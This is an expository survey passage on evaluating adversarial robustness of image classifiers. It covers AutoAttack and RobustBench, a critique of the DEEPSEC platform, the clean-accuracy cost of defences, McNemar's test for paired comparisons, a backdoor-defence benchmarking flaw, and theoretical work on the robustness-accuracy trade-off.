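Croce and Hein compared the effects of step size and loss on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, the best fixed setting of ordinary PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.8%. Automatic step sizes lowered this to 54.0%, and adding the new loss lowered it to 48.5%, so most of the improvement came from the loss. They then ran the full set of attacks on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 points.

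AutoAttack is now the basis of *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended image classifiers. *RobustBench* fixes the attack budget at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The organisers run the attacks themselves instead of relying on the developers' results.

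RobustBench accepts only models that meet three conditions. The model must have gradients that are generally not zero, because gradient-based attacks are useless otherwise and attacks without gradients tend to be weaker. It must give the same output every time for the same input, because randomness makes gradients noisy and varying answers change what robust accuracy means. It must not run an optimisation procedure each time it classifies an image, because getting gradients through such a procedure is very difficult or takes a great deal of computation.

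These rules exclude many purification methods and other defences that process the input, but exclusion doesn't show that a defence is weak. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness, and they plan to relax the rules if reliable standard tests for such models appear. Until then, an AutoAttack figure alone is poor evidence of robustness for a defence that breaks the rules.

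For the models the leaderboard admits, AutoAttack seems to come close to the best available attacks. The top three CIFAR-10 models on an early version of the leaderboard scored 66.58%, 65.88% and 64.64% under AutoAttack, and the lowest figures anyone had obtained for them by other means were 66.56%, 65.87% and 64.58%. Developers may still tune a defence specifically to survive AutoAttack's four attacks, so the organisers invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks and publish any lower result. The software also flags figures that may be unreliable.

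### DEEPSEC, a comparison that misled

*DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019) compared 16 attacks and 13 defences on a single platform, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. It ran the attacks only on an undefended model, then tested every defended model on the same saved adversarial images.

In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, Carlini (2019) argued that this measures only whether attacks transfer from one model to another. The platform also ranked defences by their average result over many attacks that used different norms, so the average did not represent any real attacker.

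Some of DEEPSEC's attacks contained errors. It reported that FGSM fooled its digit classifier 30.4% of the time at a budget of 0.3, but Carlini's version of the attack reached 66% on the same model. DEEPSEC's PGD attack reached 82.4%, compared with 100% in earlier work. Its version of adversarial training with PGD was also faulty. It trained a small network for 20 passes through the data and mixed in unaltered images, whereas the original method trained a large network for 83 passes on attacked images only. DEEPSEC then ranked this method below a weaker form of adversarial training, contrary to earlier results.

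Other DEEPSEC results could not support a ranking even with correct code, because results can vary widely between runs and DEEPSEC published no margins of error. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM attack 16 times, its success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With that much variation, two single runs would have to differ by about 19 points before the difference was clearly more than chance.

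The platform also tested each attack only on the images with which it had already fooled the undefended model. One attack, LLC, therefore had a higher success rate against PGD adversarial training than its iterated version, ILLC, even though it succeeded on fewer images. LLC succeeded on 39% of 134 images (about 52), and ILLC on 16.3% of 1,000 (163).

Some of the budgets were too large for a meaningful test of robustness, since changing each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 can turn any picture plain grey. Attacks on the digits succeeded less often at a budget of 0.6 than at 0.2, which is a warning sign of a failing attack.

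Carlini also raised the main problem on the project's GitHub page, in a post titled *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019). The project's maintainer replied that the paper had stated at the start that it assumed an attacker who knows the model but not the defence. The maintainer added that adaptive attacks depend on their designer's skill, and that nobody can prove a given attack is the best possible. Carlini answered that the paper's broad conclusions, such as its claim that all the defences were "more or less" effective, left out this assumption. A speaker at another conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that existing defences work in the white-box setting.

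The maintainer's point about skill is true of every robustness figure that comes from attacks. It is a reason to treat such figures as upper bounds, and replaying old images makes those bounds much looser. It doesn't excuse the coding errors. Croce and colleagues later repeated several of Carlini's criticisms when explaining how RobustBench differs. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, DEEPSEC's developers last changed the code in May 2019 and left 15 issues open.

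### Testing several defences fairly

A team that wants to compare several defences can avoid these errors by working in a fixed order.

1. Choose one threat model before testing begins, with a budget too small to change an image's true label. If the developers of a defence claimed protection only under some other threat model, say so beside its result.
2. Give every defence the same training data and the same base model, and train an undefended copy as a baseline. Extra data alone can improve both clean and robust accuracy. If one defence needs a large network, use the large network for all of them. Run the developers' own code where possible and check that it reproduces their clean accuracy.
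3. Tune each defence on validation images, with the same number of trials for each. Leave the test images alone until the settings are final.
4. Run AutoAttack, or another standard attack, directly on every defended model. Confirm that it defeats the undefended model on nearly every image, and check that all the altered images are within the budget.
5. Design an adaptive attack for each defence, with full access to its code. If the developers change the defence afterwards, attack it again.
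6. Allow the same ε, the same minimum number of steps and restarts, and the same amount of expert time for each defence. Continue any attack that is still making progress.
7. Look for the signs of gradient masking. Count an image as correct only if it survives every attack, and publish the result for each image along with the code.

Equal attack budgets should not be defined by computing time. An attack that averages over ten random draws per step needs ten times as many gradients as an ordinary one, so a time limit would make a defence look more robust simply because it is random. Athalye and colleagues likewise argue that taking ten seconds to attack instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

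Expert effort is harder to equalise. A defence may rank first because the person attacking it had less experience or missed an idea. Adapting each attack that succeeds against one defence and trying it on the others reduces this risk. Asking the developers of each defence to attack the others also helps, since they have a reason to succeed.

Much of the work of retesting defences is getting them to run. According to Carlini and colleagues, rebuilding the defences for the 2018 retest took five times as long as attacking them. Only four of the nine had complete source code. By 2020, Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defences they tested. Carlini and colleagues also published a checklist of common testing errors but called its items "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defence might pass every item and some of the strongest defences fail at least one.

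### When attackers do not know the defence

The assumption behind DEEPSEC has some basis, because many real attackers will download a standard attack, try it and give up if it fails. Testing against an expert with full access to the code may seem to measure a danger most operators never face.

A defence can stop existing attacks without making the model any more secure. Carlini compares such a defence to a processor that stores the bytes of each number in an unusual order. No existing malware would run on it, but malware authors would only need to adjust their programs. Ranking defences by how well they stop existing attacks therefore favours unusual defences, whether or not they are more secure.

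Attackers can also beat a defence without knowing about it. Square Attack uses only the scores that the defended model returns, so it can be run against any defence in place without being adapted to it. Even attacks prepared on another model sometimes succeed. The detection method in the 2018 retest missed adversarial examples that Athalye and colleagues had made on the original classifier without taking the detector into account.

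A test with uninformed attackers is still useful if the tester labels it that way and reports it next to the adaptive result. It estimates how a system would fare against people reusing public attacks, who may be the only attackers a low-value target faces. If two defences do equally well against adaptive attacks, the one that stops more public attacks is the better choice. That advantage can vanish once someone publishes an attack on the defence, so an operator who relies on it must be able to replace the defence quickly.

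## What a defence costs in ordinary accuracy

A defended model often makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs than an undefended one. The clean-accuracy gap measures this cost:

clean-accuracy gap = clean accuracy of the defended model − clean accuracy of a stated undefended model

The accuracy gap is the defended model's clean accuracy minus the undefended model's, in percentage points, so a negative gap is a loss. Papers on defences usually report only the defended model's accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the example of a defended model with 84% clean accuracy, which may have lost 2 points or 10. If the undefended model scores 86%, errors rise from 14 to 16 per 100 inputs. If it scores 94%, they rise from 6 to 16. For an operator who is rarely attacked, the higher error rate applies to almost all inputs.

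### Choosing the baseline

The size of the gap depends on which undefended model serves as the baseline. One of the defended models on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 73.85% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The network is a WRN-28-10, a "wide residual network" with 28 layers, ten times as wide as the standard design. Bunzel's baselines give it three different gaps:

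| Undefended baseline | Baseline accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 80.75% | −6.90 |
| Typical (median) published model | 90.95% | −17.10 |
| Best published model, of any year or up to the same year | 96.08% | −22.23 |

Comparing a defended model with an undefended one of the same architecture measures the accuracy lost to defensive training, provided everything else about the training was the same. This comparison suits a developer who has already chosen a network. Comparing it with the median published classifier shows how it performs relative to ordinary models, but the difference combines the effect of the defence with the effect of using a different network. Comparing it with the best ordinary model shows how much accuracy an operator gives up by choosing robustness, if the operator could run that model. Using the best ordinary model from the same year accounts for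 progress in ordinary classification, so it is useful for following the gap over time.

Comparing every defence with the same baseline ranks them by final accuracy, whichever baseline is used, because it subtracts the same number from each. Comparing each defence with an undefended network of the same architecture can change that order. Suppose a small network falls from 84% to 80% when defended, and a large one from 93% to 85%. The small network loses 4 points and the large one 8, but the large one is still more accurate. An operator who can run either should compare their final accuracy.

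### The gap across 186 models

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 defended models from RobustBench, covering four settings, with published figures for undefended models. The best and median undefended figures came from Papers with Code, an online collection of leaderboards. The table shows the mean gap in each setting.

| Setting | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to best of same year | Gap to median | Gap to same architecture |
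|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −11.92 | −11.41 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −7.70 | −7.11 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −29.40 | −24.34 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −17.76 | −9.48 | −8.52 |

On average, defended models are less accurate than undefended ones in every comparison, though the CIFAR-100 gap of −17.47 is probably too large because of an error in the baseline. Comparing each defended model with the best undefended model of the same year gives almost the same gap as using the best of any year, because the top undefended scores date from 2019–2020 on the CIFAR sets and 2022 on ImageNet, and hardly any defended models are older. On ImageNet, the gap to the best undefended model is nearly twice the gap to the median one, so a paper could make the same defence's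 accuracy loss look small or large by its choice of baseline.

The averages include some models that nobody would deploy as a defence. According to RobustBench, four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ setting have a robust accuracy below 2%. In that setting, a five-layer network whose robustness is proven loses the most ordinary accuracy, 54.77 points, and a system that mixes a defended network with an undefended one loses the least, 4.27 points.

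The ten most robust models in each setting lose less. Bunzel compared them with undefended models listed as using no extra training data:

| Setting | Mean clean accuracy, top ten | Gap to best | Gap to median |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.65% | −5.85 | −5.05 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 93.80% | −5.70 | −4.90 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 74.87% | −21.21 | −15.13 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 77.94% | −13.06 | −4.56 |

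The most robust models are also more accurate than the average defended model. Their developers used far more data and computation, which can raise both robustness and accuracy, so this doesn't show that robustness itself improves accuracy. Nine of the top ten CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ setting use 20 million to 300 million synthetic training images, whereas CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training images.

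Bunzel picked the top ten models by their AutoAttack results. One of the CIFAR-10 models scores 71.28% under AutoAttack but only 64.20% under the strongest attack known against it, which would put it outside the top ten. Replacing it with the next model changes the mean gap only from −5.85 to −5.98.

### The trend by year

The next table compares each year's defended models with the best undefended model available by that year. Bunzel had no ImageNet models from 2018 or 2021.

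| Year | CIFAR-10 (ℓ∞), mean clean accuracy | Gap | ImageNet, mean clean accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | −6.43 | – | – |
| 2019 | 86.99% | −12.38 | 62.56% | −24.98 |
| 2020 | 84.56% | −14.94 | 60.25% | −29.95 |
| 2021 | 88.39% | −11.11 | – | – |
| 2022 | 87.50% | −12.00 | 72.64% | −18.36 |
| 2023 | 93.16% | −6.34 | 75.88% | −15.12 |
| 2024 | 91.42% | −8.08 | 77.35% | −13.65 |

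From 2020 to 2024 the ImageNet gap fell by more than half, and the CIFAR-10 gap by nearly half. The 2018 row for CIFAR-10 contains a single defended model, and its baseline of 93.57% is too low, because *Wide Residual Networks* (2016) had already reported 96.0%. With 96.0% as the baseline, the 2018 gap would be −8.86.

The apparent setback in 2024 comes from three of that year's ten models, which score between 85% and 87%. The other seven average 93.7%, slightly above the four models from 2023. RobustBench lists nothing newer than 2024 in this setting, and Bunzel lists nothing newer in any of the four settings, so the table can't show whether the gap has narrowed since.

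### How good the baselines are

Bunzel matched 184 of the 186 models to a baseline by architecture, but 94 of these matches are approximate. They use a related network because nobody had published an undefended accuracy for the exact one. For WRN-70-16, a very large network common among the top defences, Bunzel used WRN-40-8, which scores 95.34% on CIFAR-10. That is a weak substitute, since WRN-28-10, which is also smaller than WRN-70-16, reaches 96.0%. Three defended WRN-70-16 models in the ℓ2 setting appear to beat their undefended baseline by up to 0.40 points, but none reaches 96.0%.

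On CIFAR-100, the substitute baseline seems plainly wrong. Bunzel puts a defended WRN-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy 20.21 points below its baseline, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. That figure is WRN-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier task, and *Wide Residual Networks* gives no CIFAR-100 result for that network. The largest same-architecture loss on CIFAR-100, 34.48 points, implies the same baseline. The best CIFAR-100 result in *Wide Residual Networks* is 81.7%, for a WRN-40-10. Measured against that, the 75.13% model loses 6.6 points instead of 20.2.

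Using only the 90 exact matches avoids the problem. The mean gap on CIFAR-100 shrinks from −17.47 to −13.96, though only ten models remain. The gap widens slightly on CIFAR-10, to −7.92 in the ℓ∞ setting and −4.04 in the ℓ2 setting, and stays the same on ImageNet, where every match was exact. Approximate matching therefore doesn't explain the loss.

Comparing a defended network with an undefended one of the same architecture still doesn't control for differences in training. RobustBench's undefended WRN-28-10 scores 94.78% on CIFAR-10, 1.2 points less than the same network in *Wide Residual Networks*, because it was trained differently. A defended WRN-28-10 that scores 92.44% is 2.3 points below the RobustBench baseline and 3.6 below the other. When the gap is this small, differences in training can account for a third of it.

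The leaderboard baselines have weaknesses too. Papers with Code had only 20 to 22 entries for each CIFAR set, so adding or removing a few could shift the median. Its ImageNet entries include accuracies as low as 38.1%, from models that learned from only a few examples. Excluding models that used extra training data did not change the best score in any setting, although it should have lowered it. Bunzel warns that the label marking such models is imperfect.

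### Training the same model twice

A controlled comparison removes most of these problems. The developer trains one model with the defence and one without, using the same architecture, data, image augmentation and number of passes through the data, and tunes both equally well. If the defended model had 50 million synthetic images, the undefended one should have them too, because the extra data may otherwise hide some of the accuracy lost to the defence. For a defence that only processes the input, such as compression, the control is the same model with that step switched off.

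*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) compared ordinary and adversarial training on ImageNet. A ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, scored 75.80% after ordinary training and 50.99% after adversarial training, a loss of 24.8 points. Networks with 101 and 152 layers lost about 22 and 20 points. The perturbation budget in training was 16/255, four times the budget in Bunzel's ImageNet setting, so these results are not a fair estimate of the accuracy lost to protection at 4/255.

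Research on backdoors shows how measurements of a defence's effect on accuracy can go wrong without a control. In a backdoor attack, someone poisons the training data so that a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, later makes the model give a chosen answer. Defences are meant to remove the backdoor from the trained model, often by training it further on clean data. BackdoorBench, a public leaderboard, calculates the accuracy lost by comparing the poisoned model's accuracy on clean inputs before and after the defence.

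In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found that for three of BackdoorBench's sixteen attacks, the model was badly trained before any defence was applied. Training normally ends with a falling learning rate, which lets the model converge. For these three attacks, the configuration file scheduled the first reduction for pass 100, but training stopped after 100 passes, so the learning rate never fell. Almost any further training improved these models, and the leaderboard recorded the improvement as an accuracy gain from the defence.

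To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues applied the same defences to a "twin", a model trained in the same way but with at most ten poisoned images and no working backdoor. They then changed only the learning-rate schedule. The table shows the average change in the twin's clean accuracy across three defences that train the model further.

| Attack whose training set-up the twin copied | Learning rate never falls | Learning rate falls normally |
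|---|---|---|
| WaNet | +1.84 | −0.78 |
| BadNets | +2.08 | −0.50 |

In both set-ups, the defences appeared to improve a badly trained model and slightly harmed a well-trained one. Across all 44 training runs, whether the average effect was positive or negative depended on the training schedule.

Xu and colleagues read 48 papers proposing backdoor defences and found two whose claims of no accuracy loss depended on these badly trained models. One, on a defence called CGD, reported a 3.4% improvement for WaNet. When Xu and colleagues reran CGD on the twin, accuracy rose 2.43 points with the faulty schedule and fell 0.41 points with the corrected one.

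The twin also shows how much accuracy a defence takes from a model that had nothing wrong with it. Under the BadNets set-up, seven of the eight defences lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, and the eighth ruined the model. Within any one attack, the faulty schedule did not change how the defences ranked by accuracy loss, because they all started from the same model. The schedule does matter when judging whether a defence is worth the accuracy it loses, or when comparing losses across attacks.

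### Decisions fixed and broken

Even in a well-controlled comparison, the clean-accuracy gap is a net figure, because a defence usually corrects some of the undefended model's mistakes and introduces new ones. If it corrects f of N predictions and makes b others wrong, the gap is (f − b)/N.

Little can be learned about f and b from published totals. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, RobustBench's undefended WRN-28-10 gets 9,478 right, and the defended model with 92.44% accuracy gets 9,244 right. The defended model may have broken 234 decisions and fixed none, or broken 756 and fixed all 522 of the original mistakes, or fallen anywhere in between. Finding out which requires the results for each image.

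In the following invented example, an undefended model gets 900 of 1,000 images right, and two defences each reduce this to 880.

| Result on the 1,000 images | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the defence | 875 | 810 |
| Broken by the defence | 25 | 90 |
| Fixed by the defence | 5 | 70 |
| Wrong with and without the defence | 95 | 30 |
| Clean-accuracy gap | −2 points | −2 points |

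Defence A changes whether the model is right on 30 images, and defence B does so on 160. B is more disruptive for an operator replacing a working system, because the model now gets 90 images wrong that it used to get right, and any rules or human checks built around the old model's mistakes may no longer work.

McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, asks whether the difference between b and f could be chance. It ignores the images on which both models are right or both are wrong. If the defence made no difference to accuracy overall, each remaining image would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

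χ² = (b − f)² / (b + f)

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Defence A gives 20²/30, or 13.3, so its loss is almost certainly real. Defence B gives 20²/160, or 2.5, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 13% of the time. The evidence that B lowers accuracy is therefore weak, although its measured gap is the same as A's.

The formula is unreliable when few images changed. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) switches to exact coin-toss probabilities when b + f is below 25. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 8 fixes and 1 break among 20 cases. The probability that nine fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly, in either direction, is 20/512, or 3.9%.

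Pairing the results image by image, as in a comparison between two defences, cuts the margin of error on A's 2-point loss from about ±2.7 points to ±1.1.

A statistically significant loss of accuracy can be small. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, checked whether compressing language models made them less accurate, using a one-sided version of McNemar's test that looks only for losses. With about 20,000 questions, the test detected a loss of only 0.3 percentage points. A model can also change many of its answers without becoming less accurate. On 8.71% of questions, either one compressed model or the original was right, but not both, and overall accuracy barely changed. Another compressed model differed from the original in this way on 9.03% of questions and lost 0.79 percentage points, which the test clearly detected.

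Some changes would happen without any defence. Kübler and colleagues found that running the same model again switched 1.3% of its answers between right and wrong, because of tiny rounding differences. Retraining a classifier from a new random starting point can also change individual decisions, so a developer should train at least two undefended copies and count the differences between them. If they disagree on 140 of 1,000 images, most of defence B's 160 changes may have nothing to do with the defence. McNemar's test can't detect this, since it compares two particular trained models. To show that the defence itself causes the loss, the developer must repeat the comparison over several training runs.

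## Whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable

If greater robustness always lowers clean accuracy, developers can only choose a balance between the two. But if the loss comes from too little data or poor training methods, more data or better methods should reduce it. The argument that the loss is unavoidable began with a proof about artificial data.

### Data on which the loss is certain

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed data on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of features:

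- One strong feature equals the label with probability p, and otherwise equals its opposite.
- Each of d weak features is a random number from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η (eta) is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 does so 99.9% of the time because the random variation mostly cancels out. The strong feature is right 95% of the time, so a classifier built only for clean accuracy should use the average.

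Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η, or 0.06. Moving each weak feature by the full 2η against the label shifts its mean from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then look exactly like those of the opposite class, and a classifier that uses their average is right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that, against this attacker, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

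pδ / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.95 × 0.01 / 0.05, or 19%.

The limit comes from inputs on which the strong and weak features disagree. Without an attack, the strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, while the weak features together still indicate the right label. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of these, because it can be wrong on only 1% of all inputs. Under attack, the features disagree on the 95% of inputs where the strong feature is right. The classifier cannot distinguish these inputs from the clean ones on which the features disagree, so it still follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, which makes it right on at most 19% of all inputs. On the other 5%, every feature now indicates the wrong label.

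A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack. Giving up four points of clean accuracy therefore raises robust accuracy from at most 19% to 95%. More training data would not remove this trade-off, because the limit applies even if the classifier is designed with exact knowledge of the distribution.

The proof assumes that the strong feature is sometimes wrong and that the attacker's budget is large enough to reverse the weak features. An attacked input from one class can then be indistinguishable from an ordinary input of the other. This may not be true of real images, since people can usually still recognise an attacked picture of a cat.

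Tsipras and colleagues gave two replies. The first is that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. The second is that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current models may depend on fragile features and lose accuracy when training stops them from using those features. The second reply explains why today's models lose accuracy, but it does not show that all future models must.

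Under this explanation, a larger budget makes more features unusable, so the loss of accuracy should grow with the budget. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this prediction. Clean accuracy was 92.2% after ordinary training, and 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% after adversarial training at ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

Later theory has not extended the result to all data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states it as a theorem about certain distributions. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies another kind of artificial data and proves that, even with unlimited data, adversarial training reduces clean accuracy by a fixed amount under some conditions and not at all under others.

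### Ordinary error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

Ordinary error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model gets right but that are close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. A classifier with 90% clean accuracy and 55% robust accuracy has an ordinary error of 10% and a boundary error of 35%. The training method TRADES uses this split to balance the two errors.

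Reducing either ordinary error or boundary error can increase the other. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into stripes of width ε whose labels alternate between positive and negative. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no ordinary error, but an attacker can push every input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an ordinary error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%.

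If the stripes were separated by empty gaps wider than 2ε, a classifier could place its boundaries in the middle of the gaps and make no errors of either kind. Whether a trade-off is necessary therefore depends on how far apart the classes are.

### How far apart real images are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances in four image datasets. Two images from different classes must be more than 2ε apart, or an attacker could turn both into the same picture. The closest such pair in the CIFAR-10 training set was 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, compared with a 2ε of 0.062. For SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the distance was 0.094 after they removed three duplicate or noisy images. The closest pair in the German traffic signs that Risse and colleagues measured was 0.07 apart, which would only narrowly pass the same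 test.

Yang and colleagues then proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at budget r. It assigns each image to the class that contains the nearest possible real picture. A real picture of a cat is at least 2r from every other class. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from the cat class and more than r from every other class, so the label stays the same.

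This classifier needs every possible picture of a cat for comparison, but a developer has only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the images in the datasets. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows that a classifier with 100% robust accuracy can exist and still be impossible to learn. It describes a family of artificial distributions, each of which has such a classifier. One algorithm can learn from a sample to classify ordinary inputs perfectly, but no algorithm reaches an average robust accuracy of 51% across the family. This is because a fragile feature always identifies the label, while the robust features determine it by a rule that cannot be learned from the sample.

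Yang and colleagues' own experiments also point to a learning problem. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a network correctly classified about 93% of its training images under attack, but only 43.5% of the test images. The network was flexible enough to fit the attacked training images, but what it learned did not carry over to new ones.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, often helps with this problem. On SVHN, it raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1%, and its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 54.2% to 57.9%. It also raised the undefended network's clean accuracy, so the gap between the two networks on clean data narrowed only from 4.2 to 3.6 points.

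### Too little training data

Adding correct examples to a training set can make a model less accurate. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs.

A small version has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the true answer is always x₁. Before training on any relevant data, the model gives both inputs a weight of 0. The developer then adds one correct example, in which both inputs and the answer are 1. Many pairs of weights fit this example, and a training method that favours small weights sets each to 0.5.

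Suppose the two inputs vary independently around zero, x₁ with a variance of 1 and x₂ with a variance of 10. Adding the example raises the average squared error from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10, or 2.75. The weight on x₁ becomes more accurate but the weight on x₂ becomes less accurate, which matters more because x₂ varies more. A second suitable example would correct both weights.

Adversarial training also adds examples (altered images with their original labels), so it can distort a model in the same way when data is scarce. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarially trained models shrank as the labelled training set grew.

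They also tested robust self-training, which uses unlabelled images. An ordinary model labels the extra images, and a second model is then adversarially trained on these and the original data. The table shows results for a WRN-28-10 with 500,000 extra images and a budget of 8/255. The robust accuracy figures come from a 20-step gradient attack, so a stronger attack might lower them.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
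|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Training both models on the extra images cut the clean-accuracy gap by about two fifths, from 7.9 points to 4.6. It also raised robust accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues had seen a different trend. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on handwritten digits, but reduced it as the training set grew. Theoretical work by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues summarise, may reconcile the two findings. The loss of accuracy under a small perturbation budget first grows with the amount of data and later shrinks to zero. If the budget is large enough to change an input's true label, some loss remains however much data there is.

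### The training method

Part of the loss may come from how adversarial training measures error. Suppose a blurred picture has a 90% chance of showing a cat, and a slightly altered version has a 70% chance. The usual robust error compares the model's answer for the altered picture with the 90% that was correct for the original. It therefore penalises a model that gives the true probability for both pictures. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue that this penalty makes models change their answers too little from one picture to the next.

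Pang and colleagues propose an alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), which compares the model's answer for each altered picture with the true probability for that same picture, so a model that always gives the true probabilities has no error. SCORE changes only the training target. They still measure robust accuracy in the usual way, because they assume that the most likely label stays the same for every alteration within the budget.

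Nobody knows the true probabilities for real photographs, so Pang and colleagues train with a squared-error loss that indirectly limits SCORE. On CIFAR-10, with a small network and no extra data, switching TRADES to this loss raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.5% and barely changed robust accuracy under AutoAttack. With standard adversarial training, the switch raised robust accuracy by one percentage point and left clean accuracy about the same.

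Pang and colleagues reported a larger gain in clean accuracy, from 86.0% to 88.6%, for a WRN-28-10 trained with a million synthetic images. Much of the gain probably came from giving robustness less weight during training. In their runs with the new loss, halving that weight raised clean accuracy from 86.6% to 88.6% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. They also concede that a trade-off remains in practice when data is limited.

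More recent work suggests that standard adversarial training gives up some accuracy for no benefit. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, identified the training images whose predicted label an attacker could change with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Using weaker attacks on these images during training raised clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness. Weakening the attacks on the other images made the model much less robust.

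In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) instead traces part of the trade-off to a network's last layer. The usual last layer reacts strongly to small differences, which helps it separate similar classes but also helps an attacker. A layer that measures the distance to a typical example of each class is less sensitive and less accurate. Wang proposes combining the two, but the combination masks its gradients, so the evidence for it depends on an attack that Wang designed specially.

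### Model size

A robust classifier may need a more complicated decision boundary than an ordinary one. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) discusses Preetum Nakkiran's proposal that models lose accuracy because they are too simple. Yang and colleagues' results on handwritten digits support this proposal. At a budget of 0.1, the most strongly regularised version of TRADES lowered a small network's clean accuracy by 1.7 points but did not lower a larger network's. In the controlled ImageNet comparison described earlier, deeper networks also lost less accuracy, but most of the loss remained.

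Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far larger models and more data could go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is a loss that combines performance on ordinary and attacked images. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Other versions of the formula also account for the quality of the synthetic images.

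Bartoldson and colleagues used these fits to train a network that set a record at the time, with 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% clean accuracy. A later model has reached 75.28% robust accuracy, according to Bunzel. Bartoldson's group also found that earlier developers had often used too large a model and too little data. A network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record model, which had 267 million, with the same amount of training computation.

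Even with unlimited, perfect synthetic data, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. This prediction extends far beyond the models that were actually trained and assumes the same kind of network and training, so a better method could change it. It also covers only robust accuracy, so it does not show that a loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable.

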